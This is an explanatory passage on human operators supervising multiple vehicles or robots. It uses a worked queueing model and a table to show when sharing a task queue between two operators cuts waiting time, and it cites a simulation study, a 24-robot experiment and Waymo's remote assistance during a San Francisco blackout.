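A colleague can take some of an overloaded operator's work. In the 2014 simulation by Gao, Cummings and Solovey, a second operator's help was useful when the load was uneven but unnecessary when it was even.

A simple queue shows why. Suppose two operators each have their own vehicles, tasks take 30 seconds on average, and both the tasks and the gaps between them vary at random. Shifting the load from 70% each to 90% and 50% raises the average wait from 70 seconds to 184, because most tasks go to the operator with the long queue. Now let both take tasks from a single shared queue:

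average wait = task length × utilization² ÷ (1 − utilization²)

| Arrangement | Even load (70% and 70%) | Uneven load (90% and 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Separate queues | 70 seconds | 184 seconds |
| Shared queue | 29 seconds | 29 seconds |
| Shared queue with 5 extra seconds per task | 70 seconds | 70 seconds |

Sharing tasks shortens the wait even when both operators have the same load, because one is sometimes free while the other has a queue. But operators need time to agree on who does what, and they may also need time to work out what an unfamiliar vehicle is doing. If this adds 5 seconds to each task, both operators are busy 82% of the time, and sharing brings no benefit when their loads are equal. When the loads are unequal, sharing still cuts the average wait by more than half.

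The experiment with 24 robots fits this pattern fairly well. Pairs that shared all the robots spent more time talking and found about as many victims as the other pairs, but they reported lower workload, so sharing may be worthwhile even when it doesn't improve the result. A designer could reduce the time spent talking by giving each operator their own vehicles and letting them hand some over only when a queue builds up. Neither operator would then have to follow every vehicle.

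A shared queue cannot help much when every operator is busy. Waymo's assistants worked as a single pool, and the San Francisco blackout still overwhelmed them.
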